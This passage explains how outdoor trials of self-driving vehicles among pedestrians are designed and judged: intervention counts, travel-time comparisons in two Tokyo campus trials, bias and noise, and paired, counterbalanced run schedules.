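# Testing Self-Driving Vehicles Outdoors among Pedestrians and Ordinary Traffic

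## What an outdoor trial of a self-driving system measures

In an outdoor trial of a self-driving system, a vehicle drives itself along a campus road or public street among pedestrians, cyclists and drivers going about their own business. Engineers run these trials because they cannot script what those people will do. They mostly report the results as shorter trips, fewer takeovers by the person on board, wider margins around pedestrians, or fewer crashes. A university group may time one car over a few runs, whereas companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to 30 November 2025, nearly half of them driverless, according to the California State Assembly's briefing paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

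### The system, the safety driver and the intervention

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that California has written into its own rules. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Emergency braking is not an automated driving system because it acts only for a moment, and neither is a feature that steers and brakes while the driver has to keep watch.

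Nearly all self-driving systems are designed to work only within stated limits on roads, speeds, weather and hours, known as their operational design domain. A campus shuttle may be fit only for dry roads, daylight and low speeds, and a good result under those conditions is not evidence of how it would perform in rain or on a ring road.

A safety driver is a person in the test vehicle who can take over at any moment. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses tests on the state's public roads, and its *Order to Adopt*, the text of its 2026 rules, requires that person to sit in the driver's seat. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the automated system's responses, and must be able to take over immediately.

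An intervention is a moment when the safety driver brakes, steers or otherwise takes over. California's experience suggests that interventions are hard to count. For years the state made companies report every "disengagement" during testing, a term defined to cover technical failures and takeovers needed for safety. The DMV dropped the reports in April 2026 because, it said, they also included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report hard braking, takeovers that follow a system failure, and cases where a driverless vehicle stops in a live lane and cannot continue. If a safety driver brakes because a working system has misjudged a pedestrian, the takeover may not count as following a system failure.

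Research groups also have to decide which interventions count as safety-related. *EponaX* (2026), a paper on a learned driving model, reports a road test in Shanghai in which safety drivers intervened 64 times in about 240 km. The paper classes only 12 of those interventions as safety-related. Most of the others concerned traffic lights and navigation, and a reader who considers a mishandled traffic light a safety matter would calculate a higher rate from the same drives.

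### From recorded data to the street

Street testing comes last and is the least convenient kind of test. In the cheapest kind, engineers feed the system sensor recordings from an earlier drive and score the path it proposes. They can repeat this exactly as often as they like, but nobody in a recording can react. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the example of a lane change that cuts in narrowly ahead of another car. In the replay the other car continues on its recorded path and the manoeuvre looks safe, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. Replay can also make a system look worse than it is. *AETHER* (2026), which presents a simulator with reactive traffic, reports that replay systematically attributes collisions to the tested system. For example, if the tested car slows where the original car did not, the recorded vehicle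 behind it keeps its recorded speed and can hit it.

How well a replay test predicts interactive driving depends on the score used. Wang and colleagues compared published results for eight driving systems, once on replayed data and once in an interactive simulator. A replay score built from safety and progress checks ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the simulator, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. The system with the best marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road came third on replay and fifth in simulation, because its caution lost it points for slowness. Eight systems is a small sample, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends treating such replay scores as proxy evidence.

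In a simulator, the system's actions change what happens next, and virtual pedestrians can respond to them. Engineers can send a virtual child into the road a thousand times without hurting anyone, but every part of the scene is a model. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this misleads engineers. A simulator that is easier than the real world produces false confidence, and one with faults of its own produces false alarms, so engineers look for defects the vehicle does not have. Of the 235 studies the paper reviews, only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor realism together with driving behaviour. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) names irregular lighting, unexpected weather and unusual behaviour by road users as typical sources of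 trouble when a system moves from virtual to real streets. Some teams combine the two by testing a real vehicle among virtual traffic.

On a closed test track, the vehicle, its sensors and its brakes are real, and the experimenters stage everything else. The track can be as simple as an empty parking lot. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the researchers parked a vehicle in such a lot to block an electric van's view, then used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind the parked vehicle. They could repeat the scene closely and at no risk to a child, but the dummy could not respond to the van as a real pedestrian might, by hesitating, waving it through or turning back halfway.

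Trials on campuses and public roads test a self-driving system among real pedestrians and drivers. The two settings overlap, since SAE International counts a private campus as "on-road" if the public may enter it. A campus usually has lower speeds, more pedestrians and class timetables that put many of them on the move at once, while a public road adds faster traffic, signals and permits. In both settings, the safety driver hides part of the system's performance, because once the driver has braked, nobody knows whether the system would have braked a moment later. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes that safeguards can mask a model's true performance.

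Regulators set out testing in stages. California requires tests under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operating conditions before a vehicle may go on public roads. A maker of light vehicles must then drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The UN took a similar approach in the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which a vehicle standards forum approved in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the UN proposals, lists virtual, track and real-world testing, followed by monitoring after deployment.

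Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat* and found no fixed order of testing. Teams choose where to test according to what they need to learn, and go back from the road to the simulator when software or scenarios change. They use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for dangerous ones, test tracks for real sensors under controlled conditions, and public roads for situations that the simulator may lack. None of the experts could name a generally accepted point at which a system is safe enough. The researchers found seven of the nine experts through their own contacts, so the sample may lean towards companies that are used to working with universities.

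### Four kinds of outcome

The results of road trials fall into four kinds, which differ greatly in how much driving it takes to see anything.

| Outcome | What the team has to record | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Travel or delivery time | Start and end time on a fixed route | Once in every completed run |
| Interventions per distance | Each takeover, its reason, and the distance driven | Often several per 100 km in a system under development |
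| Clearance and stopping distance near pedestrians | Positions of vehicle and pedestrian, many times a second | Once per encounter, so anything from none to dozens in a run |
| Crashes | Every collision, its severity, and the distance driven | Too rare to appear in most small trials |

Travel time is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread. A run is one drive of one vehicle from a fixed start to a fixed end or to the first intervention, so a run that the safety driver cuts short has no travel time. Leaving out such runs makes a system look better than it is if it needs help mainly when the road is busy. Traffic lights can also exaggerate small differences in driving. Wang and colleagues describe how a slightly slow car in simulation misses a green phase and then waits through a whole red one. On a real street, too, a two-second difference in driving can become a one-minute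 difference in travel time.

Clearance is the shortest distance between the vehicle and a pedestrian during an encounter. Stopping distance usually means how far a car travels from the start of braking to standstill, but some people use it for the gap left in front of the pedestrian, so a reader needs to know which is meant. Both measures require a rule for what counts as an encounter and a way of locating people independent of the tested system, because a car's own log contains no clearance for a pedestrian it failed to detect. Hard braking is a cruder substitute that any vehicle can record. Under California's threshold, a vehicle must lose at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The rule applies only where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more, which excludes most campus roads.

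People ultimately care about crashes, but crashes are rare. In the twelve months before a June 2026 briefing by the California State Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety regulator. Most injured no one. Since the regulator began collecting the data in 2021, companies have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Interpreting these counts requires an exposure, meaning the distance, time or number of encounters over which the events occurred, and a benchmark rate, meaning the rate of the same event among human drivers on comparable roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues estimate that the exposure needed for deaths is hundreds of millions of kilometres.

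Improving a result on one of the four kinds of measure can worsen a result on another. A car can shorten its trip by passing closer to pedestrians. A car that brakes for every shape it is unsure about keeps its distance from people but is more likely to be hit from behind. In one analysis that the Assembly cites, rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. A trial that reports only travel time, or only clearance, therefore leaves out whatever got worse as that measure improved.

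### The same drive at two hours of the day

Uncontrolled traffic means pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles whose behaviour the experimenters do not direct. Suppose a car takes 150 seconds to cross a university campus when the road is empty. At 10.20, during lectures, it slows for one cyclist and takes 155 seconds. At 10.55, when lectures end, it waits at the first crossing for a stream of students, stops again for two people who have stepped off the kerb, and then drives slowly behind a delivery van. This journey takes 240 seconds with the same software on the same route.

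The second run contains dozens of encounters with pedestrians and the first contains none, so nearly all the data on clearance come from the second. The safety driver is probably more nervous in the crowd and quicker to take over. Some students will stop to let the odd-looking car pass, and one may step in front of it to see what it does. The team could have staged either scene again on a closed track. On the campus it can choose the hour, count the people and note the weather, but it cannot reproduce the exact conditions of a run.

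### Bias, noise and the number of replicates

Suppose the team wants to compare a new system with a baseline, the older system or simple rule against which it measures progress. It runs the new system at 10.20 and the baseline at 10.55, and the new system finishes 85 seconds faster. The comparison is biased because the two systems ran in different conditions, and the students account for the gap. Twenty more runs of each system at the same two times would give a very steady average but the same wrong answer. The time of day is only the most obvious source of bias. Rain on one of the days can have the same effect, as can a safety driver who knows which system is running and trusts one of them less.

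Noise is the scatter that remains when the conditions are fair. Suppose both systems drive three times each at 10.20, and the new one takes 149, 152 and 171 seconds while the baseline takes 151, 169 and 172. The averages differ by about seven seconds, which a single van unloading in the road could cause. More runs do help here, because chance delays affect both systems and gradually even out. Noise also has sources other than people. Wang and colleagues report that the same driving model's score can differ by about five points on a simulator's 100-point scale when only the random seed changes. One tester told Song and colleagues about critical failures that occur now and then and could not be reproduced under identical conditions.

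Trials usually reduce bias by comparing systems under matched conditions, with the same route, time of day, weather and, as far as possible, traffic. The simplest method is to run each system once, back to back, from the same start. Some noise remains because different pedestrians cross during each run.

A replicate is an independent repetition that counts as one observation for a given claim. Depending on the claim, a replicate may be a run, a vehicle, a day or a site. If one car makes a hundred runs on one campus in one day, the team has up to a hundred replicates for the claim that this car was quicker on this route that day. It has only one for a claim about the vehicle model, because a slightly misaligned camera on that car would affect every run. It also has only one for a claim about ordinary weekdays, and that day may have fallen in the exam period, when students don't move between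 classes. For a claim about campuses in general, it has one campus, which may have unusually wide pavements, and more runs there would not add a replicate.

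## Timed runs with one or two cars on a campus

The smallest outdoor trials time one or two cars on a short route and compare the average time under a new method with the average under an old one. Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo have run two such trials on their Ookayama campus among the usual pedestrians and vehicles. The new method had the shorter average time in both trials, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge because the researchers did not publish the number of runs for either one.

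### The car-sharing trial

*Digital Twin-Empowered Cooperative Autonomous Car-sharing Services* (Nonomura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small car-sharing service with two automated vehicles, a one-seat RoboCar and a six-seat Toyota minivan, each with a laser scanner on its roof. Three roadside units, fixed stations with a laser scanner and a small computer, also scanned parts of the campus. The cars and roadside units sent their detections to a server, which kept a digital twin, a virtual copy of the campus updated to match the real traffic. The server used this copy to estimate how busy each road was and sent the cars their routes.

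The team let people use the service before timing anything. Users booked a car through an app, and the car drove itself to the pick-up point. Someone helped them aboard, and the car then drove them to their destination.

A separate experiment measured how much time a car saves by using information gathered by another car. The front car drove the shortest route, and the rear car then carried a user to a fixed destination. Under the baseline method, the rear car took the same route as the front car. Under the cooperative method, it used the front car's detections and took a different route to avoid congestion. The team measured the delivery time "multiple times under identical conditions" and averaged the results. The rear car took 198.95 seconds with the baseline method and 146.35 seconds with the cooperative method, a saving of 52.6 seconds.

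### What the two averages leave out

"Multiple times" could mean two runs or twenty. Both averages are exact multiples of 0.05, which is what two runs timed to a tenth of a second would give, but a larger number of runs could also produce such averages. Nonomura and colleagues also publish no measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell whether cooperation saved time consistently or one bad run raised the baseline average. Suppose four baseline runs took 157, 159, 160 and 320 seconds because a lorry blocked the road during the last one. Their average is 199 seconds, almost exactly the published figure, yet three of the four runs were only 11 to 14 seconds slower than the cooperative average. If all the baseline runs had taken between 195 and 203 seconds, chance would be a poor explanation for a gap of 52.6 seconds.

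The percentages do not agree either. A fall from 198.95 to 146.35 seconds is a reduction of 26.4 per cent, but the text gives 22.3 per cent and the abstract 22. Dividing by the smaller average gives 35.9 per cent, so using the wrong denominator does not explain the difference. The team may have calculated a percentage for each pair of runs and averaged those, or the 22.3 per cent may refer to a whole delivery with a fixed extra part, such as boarding. An extra 37 seconds in both methods would produce that figure. Nonomura and colleagues mention neither possibility, so the two averages are safer to quote than either percentage.

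The results include only the rear car's time. In a working service, the front car would also have a customer, who would be delayed by the congestion while the rear car benefited from the warning. If the front car took about as long on the yellow route as the rear car did, the cooperative method cut the total time for both cars by 13 per cent, from 398 to 345 seconds.

The front car may also have slowed the rear one. Under the baseline method both drove the same road, and a cautious prototype that stops for every pedestrian holds up any car behind it. Under the cooperative method the rear car turned off and no longer followed the prototype. Some of the 52.6 seconds could therefore be due to the front car, depending on the distance between the cars, which the researchers do not give.

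The team could keep the start, the destination and the test vehicles the same, but the "identical conditions" did not extend to pedestrians and other vehicles, which by the team's own description were moving as usual. The researchers do not report the time of day, the weather or the order of the runs, so students moving between lectures may account for part of the gap. Tossing a coin to decide which run in each pair went first would have guarded against this.

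### The missing third arm

The Tokyo experiment had two arms, each a set of runs made with one method. In the cooperative arm, the car had information from the car ahead and also drove on a different road than in the other arm. If the blue route is faster than the yellow one at that time of day, a car with no information would have saved the same 52.6 seconds by always taking it.

A third arm, in which the rear car always takes the blue route, would help separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of the blue route itself. Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that the blue route always takes 146 seconds, while the yellow one takes 199 seconds when congested and 130 when clear.

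| Rule for the rear car | Yellow route congested | Yellow route clear | Average if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yellow | 199 s | 130 s | 164.5 s |
| Always blue | 146 s | 146 s | 146 s |
| Choose with information from the front car | 146 s | 130 s | 138 s |

The informed car is on average 26.5 seconds faster than a car that always takes the yellow route, but only 8 seconds faster than one that always takes the blue route. Those 8 seconds are the benefit of having the information. They come entirely from the runs in which the yellow route is clear, because those are the only runs in which the informed car and the always-blue car take different routes.

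Nonomura and colleagues report that the cooperative car took the blue route to avoid congestion, which matches the "congested" column of the example. In that column the informed car and the always-blue car behave identically, so a third arm alone would have shown no difference between them. The team would also have needed runs with the yellow route clear, to see whether the system chooses it. A campus driver who knows that one road fills up at noon would be another reasonable baseline, and an easy one to add.

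### The freshness rule and the simulation

In their abstract, Nonomura and colleagues compare their system with shortest-path methods that ignore the freshness of information. Freshness here means how long ago a car or roadside unit last observed a road. The system estimates the travel time on each road as

T = T_free + (T_latest − T_free) × e^(−βΔ)

where T_free is the time on an empty road, T_latest is the time implied by the last observed traffic density, Δ is the age of that observation and β sets how quickly old information loses weight. A 100-metre road at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds when empty, and 40 seconds when it holds half the traffic that would jam it completely. If β is 0.01 per second, the estimate is 40 seconds immediately after the observation and about 27 seconds when the observation is 100 seconds old. The reported jam fades from the estimate, so an empty car will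 eventually drive that way again and bring back new data.

The freshness rule applies only to cars without a passenger. Once a car is carrying someone, the system sets β to zero and uses the latest traffic data, however old. In the timed experiment the rear car was carrying a user, so by the researchers' description the rule was switched off. The experiment compared a car that had current traffic information with one that had none.

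The team tested the freshness rule in simulation. Three virtual cars served a series of users while the surrounding traffic turned left, turned right or went straight at random. They repeated this with five random seeds and plotted the average with a confidence interval. With the rule, the cars completed 11.8 per cent more deliveries. In the congested phase, the peak average age of the information fell from 64.2 to 49.4 seconds.

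The gain looks much smaller in the simulation, with 11.8 per cent more deliveries, than on the campus, where cutting a trip from 198.95 to 146.35 seconds lets a car make 36 per cent more trips in an hour. The two figures measure different things, since a simulated delivery includes the drive to the pick-up point and the simulation counts all three cars. Still, the simulated figure has a stated number of repetitions and a measure of spread, while the campus figure has neither. The five seeds are replicates only for a claim about simulated traffic, which does not include the crowds that appear when lectures end.

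### The roadside-unit trial

A year later, a group that included four of the same researchers tried a different system on the same campus. For *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a roadside unit at a junction with a blind corner. Within 25 metres of the junction, the unit's computer takes over from each car's own software, plans the movements of all connected cars together and sends them steering and speed commands over Wi-Fi. When a car leaves the area, its own software takes over again.

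The trial used one real car and one virtual car that existed only in the digital twin. On one route, the real car drove from north to south while the virtual car crossed from the west, out of sight behind the corner. On the other, the real car merged onto a main road as the virtual car approached along it.

The baseline was better chosen than in the car-sharing trial. In both arms, the roadside unit detected pedestrians and vehicles and sent this information to the cars. In the baseline, each car then planned its own movements with Autoware, an open-source driving program. The two arms differed mainly in where the driving decisions were made. The comparison does not measure the value of seeing round the corner, because the baseline car had that too.

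| Measure | Cars plan for themselves | Roadside unit plans for them |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a decision | 74 ± 8 ms | 42 ± 6 ms |
| Distance from the pedestrian when stopped | 3.2 ± 0.3 m | 8.5 ± 1.1 m |
| Waiting time while stopped | 6.8 ± 0.6 s | 4.5 ± 0.4 s |
| Total time to pass the junction | 15.2 ± 1.0 s | 12.1 ± 0.8 s |

Yu and colleagues took these figures from "repeated" trials, but they do not give the number of trials or define the ±. It could be the standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary around the average. In that case, about two thirds of the baseline runs took between 14.2 and 16.2 seconds, most cooperative runs took less than 13, and the two sets hardly overlap. It could also be the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average and shrinks as runs are added. If there were ten runs per method, standard errors of 1.0 and 0.8 seconds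 would mean standard deviations of about 3.2 and 2.5 seconds. A random baseline run would then be faster than a random cooperative run more than one time in five. It is also unclear whether the figures cover one of the two routes or combine both.

The shorter wait accounted for 2.3 of the 3.1 seconds saved. How long a car waits depends partly on how fast the pedestrian walks, and Yu and colleagues do not say whether the pedestrians were passers-by or colleagues following a plan. For *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), by contrast, researchers on a campus in Linz, Austria, recruited ten people and had each cross the vehicle's path twelve times on set routes.

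The larger stopping distance cannot come from faster computing. At 20 kilometres an hour, a car travels less than 20 centimetres in the 32 milliseconds that the roadside unit saves, but the stopping distance grew by 5.3 metres. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase to the roadside unit making the car slow down earlier and more smoothly, which also let it restart sooner. That is plausible, but a car planning for itself could do the same with a larger safety margin. A test arm with Autoware set to brake earlier would show how much of the gain comes from coordination and how much from caution. The faster decisions are also partly due to equipment, since the roadside unit's desktop computer had a stronger graphics card than the car's laptop.

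### What the virtual car gains and loses

Yu and colleagues say they made the second car virtual for reasons of cost and safety. They did not want two real cars meeting in a confined area full of pedestrians, although the car-sharing trial had put two on the same campus. With a virtual car, nobody is hurt if the software makes a mistake. Yu and colleagues also expected the runs to be more repeatable. A cyclist might delay a real second car by a second, so that it reaches the blind corner too late to create a conflict. A virtual car can arrive at the right moment in every run.

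The method is also used on test tracks. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a trial at the Mcity test track in which a real car drove among virtual vehicles that reacted to it, and cites the same savings in cost and risk. But the real car was alone on that track. On a campus, pedestrians and drivers cannot see the virtual car, so people in the campus trial were reacting to only one of the two cars the software was coordinating. Nobody waits at the kerb for a virtual car or brakes behind it, and a student may walk straight through its position.

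The virtual car also lacks some of a real car's problems. Yu and colleagues measured about 100 milliseconds between the real car receiving a command and its first visible response. A virtual car has such a delay only if somebody programs it in, and it has no radio link that can fail or brakes that respond differently in the rain. The trial therefore tested coordination between two cars with the communication problems of only one, and the researchers list tests with several real cars as future work.

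### Small trials by other groups

In *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, a German team (Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues, 2026) tested two real cars among ordinary traffic at a signalised junction on a public road in Braunschweig. The team equipped the junction with cameras, radar and laser scanners. As each car approached, a roadside computer took over planning its path, and the car followed any path that passed its own safety checks.

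The researchers published no timed comparison, on the grounds that a baseline "is not possible in a real-world closed-loop system". Two planners cannot drive the same car at the same moment, but the cars could have crossed the junction on other runs with the onboard software that brought them there, as the baseline car did in Tokyo, although the traffic would have differed in each run.

Mizdrak and colleagues compared the ride with known limits for comfortable driving. In the one right turn they show for each car, sideways acceleration stayed below 1 metre per second squared in one car and below 0.68 in the other, which they consider typical of a cautious human driver. Passengers and safety drivers said they did not notice when the roadside computer took over. The delay between a car's message and the reply had a median of 49.1 milliseconds and ranged from 35.5 to 68.9, with 95 per cent of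 replies arriving within 60.

Teams testing pavement robots face similar problems at lower speed. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) describes a robot with a planner for moving through crowds, which covered 6.73 km in about one hour and 51 minutes in a campus area, on pavements and indoors. The operators took over about once every 83 seconds on the pavements, once every three minutes on the main campus and once every nine minutes indoors. The crowds were largest on the main campus, so crowding does not explain why the operators took over most often on the pavements. The researchers believe this happened because the robot could not detect steps going down and sometimes tried to drive off the edge.

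In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), on another robot for pavements and campus paths, an operator who takes over guides the robot back to a safe position and returns control to it, and the run continues to the end of the route. Every method is therefore judged on the same full route, including its busiest parts. This rule works better for counting takeovers than for measuring travel time, which would include the human's driving. Neither Tokyo team reports whether a safety driver intervened during the timed runs, or how it treated the times if one did.

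| Trial | Vehicles | Runs | Baseline or comparison | Results and spread | Traffic present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonomura and colleagues | Two real cars, one of them timed | "Multiple", no number | Shortest route | Two averages, no spread | Campus pedestrians and vehicles |
| Yu and colleagues | One real car, one virtual | "Repeated", no number | Each car plans for itself | Averages with an undefined ± | Campus pedestrians and vehicles |
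| Mizdrak and colleagues | Two real cars | No number | None on the road | Range of message delays; one turn shown per car | Live traffic at a public junction |
| *Deploying SICNav in the Field* | One robot | 6.73 km in total | Three areas | Takeover rate for each area | Pedestrians outdoors and indoors |
| *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* | Pavement robot | Several per route and method | Methods on the same routes | Takeover rate over the full route | Pedestrians on pavements and campus paths |

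### Feasibility as a finding

Both Tokyo papers have "proof of concept" in their titles, and the trials succeed as proofs of concept. Showing that a system can do something takes far less evidence than showing that it does it faster. One complete run is enough to show that a laser scanner, a roadside computer, a Wi-Fi link and a car's brakes can work together. Simulation cannot show this because it has to assume how each part behaves. Yu and colleagues measured about 29 milliseconds for the roadside unit to process its sensor data, 8.5 for the message, 42 for the decision and 100 for the car to respond, or roughly 180 in total. More than half of the delay is the car's response time, so faster planning software can remove only a small part of it. The team also based the 50 milliseconds it assumed for messages and decisions in its simulations on the real system's delays.

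Small trials can also reveal faults. The car-sharing users needed help getting into the cars, which matters for a service without staff. The robot that drove off pavements showed a gap in its sensing within two hours. In Braunschweig the message delay seemed to rise during a drive, and Mizdrak and colleagues suspect that the growing number of messages about detected objects was crowding the radio channel.

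Some researchers distinguish what they showed in simulation from what they showed on the road. *Towards Cooperative Maneuver Planning in Mixed Traffic at Urban Intersections* (2024) covers both simulations and drives with three prototype cars in public traffic. Its abstract reports shorter delays and fewer stops for the simulations, but for the road it claims only that the paper's two planners could carry out efficient cooperative manoeuvres.

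Feasibility results also depend on the site. Mizdrak and colleagues note that they used one junction under favourable conditions, without heavy traffic or deliberate loss of messages. Yu and colleagues trained their driving software in a simulated copy of the campus junction where they later tested it. Their evidence for junctions not used in training comes from simulated copies of three sites elsewhere in Japan, where they recorded 2,000 passages by automated cars.

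## Matching conditions when the traffic cannot be controlled

The researchers in the Tokyo campus trials could set a car's start and destination, but they could not control the students who walked in front of it. A team can direct the traffic on a test track, match it by running the compared systems close together in time, or measure it and correct the results afterwards. Each method removes some sources of bias and leaves others, so a careful team combines them.

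### Directing the traffic on a test track

Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test track, is laid out like a small town, with six signalised junctions, three roundabouts and a main road about 300 metres long. The Michigan paper *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports tests there with traffic staged in two ways. In the simpler one, low robot platforms carried a dummy car or a dummy child into the path of a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software. The platform tracked the Tesla by satellite positioning and adjusted its movement so that each test began at a chosen distance and speed. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten tests, five with the dummy car turning left across its path and five with the dummy child crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

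Ten tests cannot cover many situations, so the team ran a much larger set in simulation on Autoware.Universe, a version of the open-source driving program that the Tokyo researchers used. They tested 14 skills with 33 to 99 cases each and ran every case three times. The program failed a skill if it had a single collision, and it passed 6 of the 14. It hit nobody in 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but collided in 79 per cent of the cases with a pedestrian crossing elsewhere.

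Robot platforms cannot fill a town with traffic, so the team used the virtual vehicles mentioned earlier, in a simulation synchronized with the real track and its traffic lights. In Part I of the same study, the team explains how it made the simulated drivers dangerous enough to be useful for testing. They mostly drive as recorded human drivers do, but each has a small chance of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while. The team tuned these chances until the mix of simulated crashes resembled that of real crashes.

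Crashes would still be too rare to give a reliable estimate, so at critical moments the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to hit the tested car and makes it drive dangerously far more often than a human would. To correct for this, each crash counts for less in the estimate. If a human driver would run a certain red light once in 100,000 approaches and the simulator makes it happen once in 100, a resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash.

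After about 3,500 simulated laps, the team estimated that Autoware.Universe crashes 3 times per 1,000 miles, against 3 times per million miles for human drivers in Michigan. The same group's earlier estimate, in *TeraSim* (2025), was 4.2 crashes per 1,000 miles against a human rate of 1.9 per million. The estimated crash rate fell from roughly 2,000 times the human rate to 1,000 times, but much of that change came from a different human benchmark. Both Autoware rates come from simulation alone. On the track, the team drove "multiple" laps in a real Lincoln, saw similar kinds of crashes, and describes one, in which a simulated car ran a red light.

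Directed traffic is useful for finding faults that depend on an exact arrangement of vehicles. In the simulated version of one small roundabout, Autoware.Universe planned a new path around a car that was edging in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The team reported the fault and the developers fixed it. On a public road, the car might have got stuck this way once a month, and nobody could have recreated the positions that caused it.

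This control makes the tests less realistic. On the track the team bypassed the Lincoln's own perception and gave its software the exact positions of the simulated vehicles, so the trial could not reveal perception errors such as mistaking a pedestrian for a signpost. In the scripted cut-in, the other driver keeps a constant speed and does not react once the manoeuvre has begun. The setting may also affect the person on board. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of driver studies, warns that people may feel less danger, and so behave differently, when there is little risk and no normal traffic.

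Even in a simulated town, two systems do not meet identical traffic throughout a route. A team can start both from the same scene, but once one brakes earlier than the other, the simulated drivers respond and the two runs diverge.

### Runs in pairs

Much of the practical advice on running compared systems close together in time comes from robotics laboratories, which cannot repeat their conditions exactly either. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts. After the laboratory was reorganised, the same controller, starting from the same shirt positions, succeeded in 0 of 8. If the researchers had tested one controller before the reorganisation and a different one after it, they would have blamed the second controller for failures caused by the change in the room.

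Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend testing all the systems in one session and switching between them. In a road trial, this means driving the back-to-back pairs described earlier. Conditions must match within a pair but may differ between pairs. *RoboArena* (2025), a scheme for comparing robot controllers two at a time, requires evaluators to set up the scene almost identically for both controllers but lets them move the robot to another place for the next comparison. A car team can likewise drive one pair in sunshine and another in drizzle, as long as the drizzle lasts for both runs.

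Pairing also reduces noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the two runs of a pair, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If run times have a standard deviation of 30 seconds and the two runs in a pair are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the difference between them has a standard deviation of 42 seconds. If the same crowd slows both runs, ρ might be 0.8, and the standard deviation of the difference falls to 19 seconds. An unpaired trial would then need five times as many runs to be equally precise. Pairing helps less as the time between the two runs grows, because the crowd has time to change.

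Random order alone matches conditions less well. *HappyRouting* (2024) had 13 people drive both the fastest route and one that software had chosen to make them happier. An app hid which was which, and the order was random, with seven starting on the happy route and six on the fast one. The researchers deliberately let the time of day, the car and the traffic vary, to keep the drives natural. The happy route took about 14 minutes and the fast one about 12. A single traffic jam could outweigh that two-minute difference for any one driver, and random order only makes the jam equally likely to affect either route.

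### A schedule for twelve runs

Suppose a campus team has time for six runs with a new system and six with a baseline. Lectures end at 10.55, so on each of three weekdays the team starts runs at 10.10, 10.20, 10.30 and 10.40, always from the same painted line. The first two runs of the day form one pair and the last two another, with each system driving once per pair. Each day is a block, which is a group of runs within which the team balances the order. The new system goes first in one pair and second in the other, and a coin toss each morning decides in which pair it goes first.

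| Day | 10.10 | 10.20 | 10.30 | 10.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | New | Baseline | Baseline | New |
| Wednesday | Baseline | New | New | Baseline |
| Thursday | Baseline | New | New | Baseline |

Suppose that the two systems are equally fast, that the paths fill up each day so that each run takes 2 seconds longer than the one before it, and that rain on Thursday adds 12 seconds to every run. A team that did all six new runs first and then all six baseline runs would find the new system about 9 seconds faster. Eight of those seconds would come from the rain, which would slow four baseline runs and no new ones, and the rest would come from the paths filling up. If the team used pairs but always drove the new system first, the rain would cancel out, but the new system would still appear 2 seconds faster. With the schedule in the table, the difference is zero.

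The cancellation is exact only for steady drift. If a tour group crosses the road at 10.40 on Thursday and delays a baseline run, no other run offsets that delay. But the coin toss made the group equally likely to delay either system.

*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a comparison of training methods for robot arms, applies the same logic to more than two versions. It runs every version in random order from one starting position before moving to the next, which spreads gradual changes in light, wear and the operator's attention roughly evenly across the versions. Another option is the balanced Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition appears equally often in every position and directly after every other condition. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025), a simulator study of a warning system for overtaking, uses such squares to eliminate order and carry-over effects.

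### What the first car leaves behind

Carry-over is any effect the first run has on the second. A cautious car may stop at a crossing and let thirty waiting students over, leaving the kerb empty when the next car arrives. It may also leave a queue of impatient drivers, or attract people who stay to film the second car.

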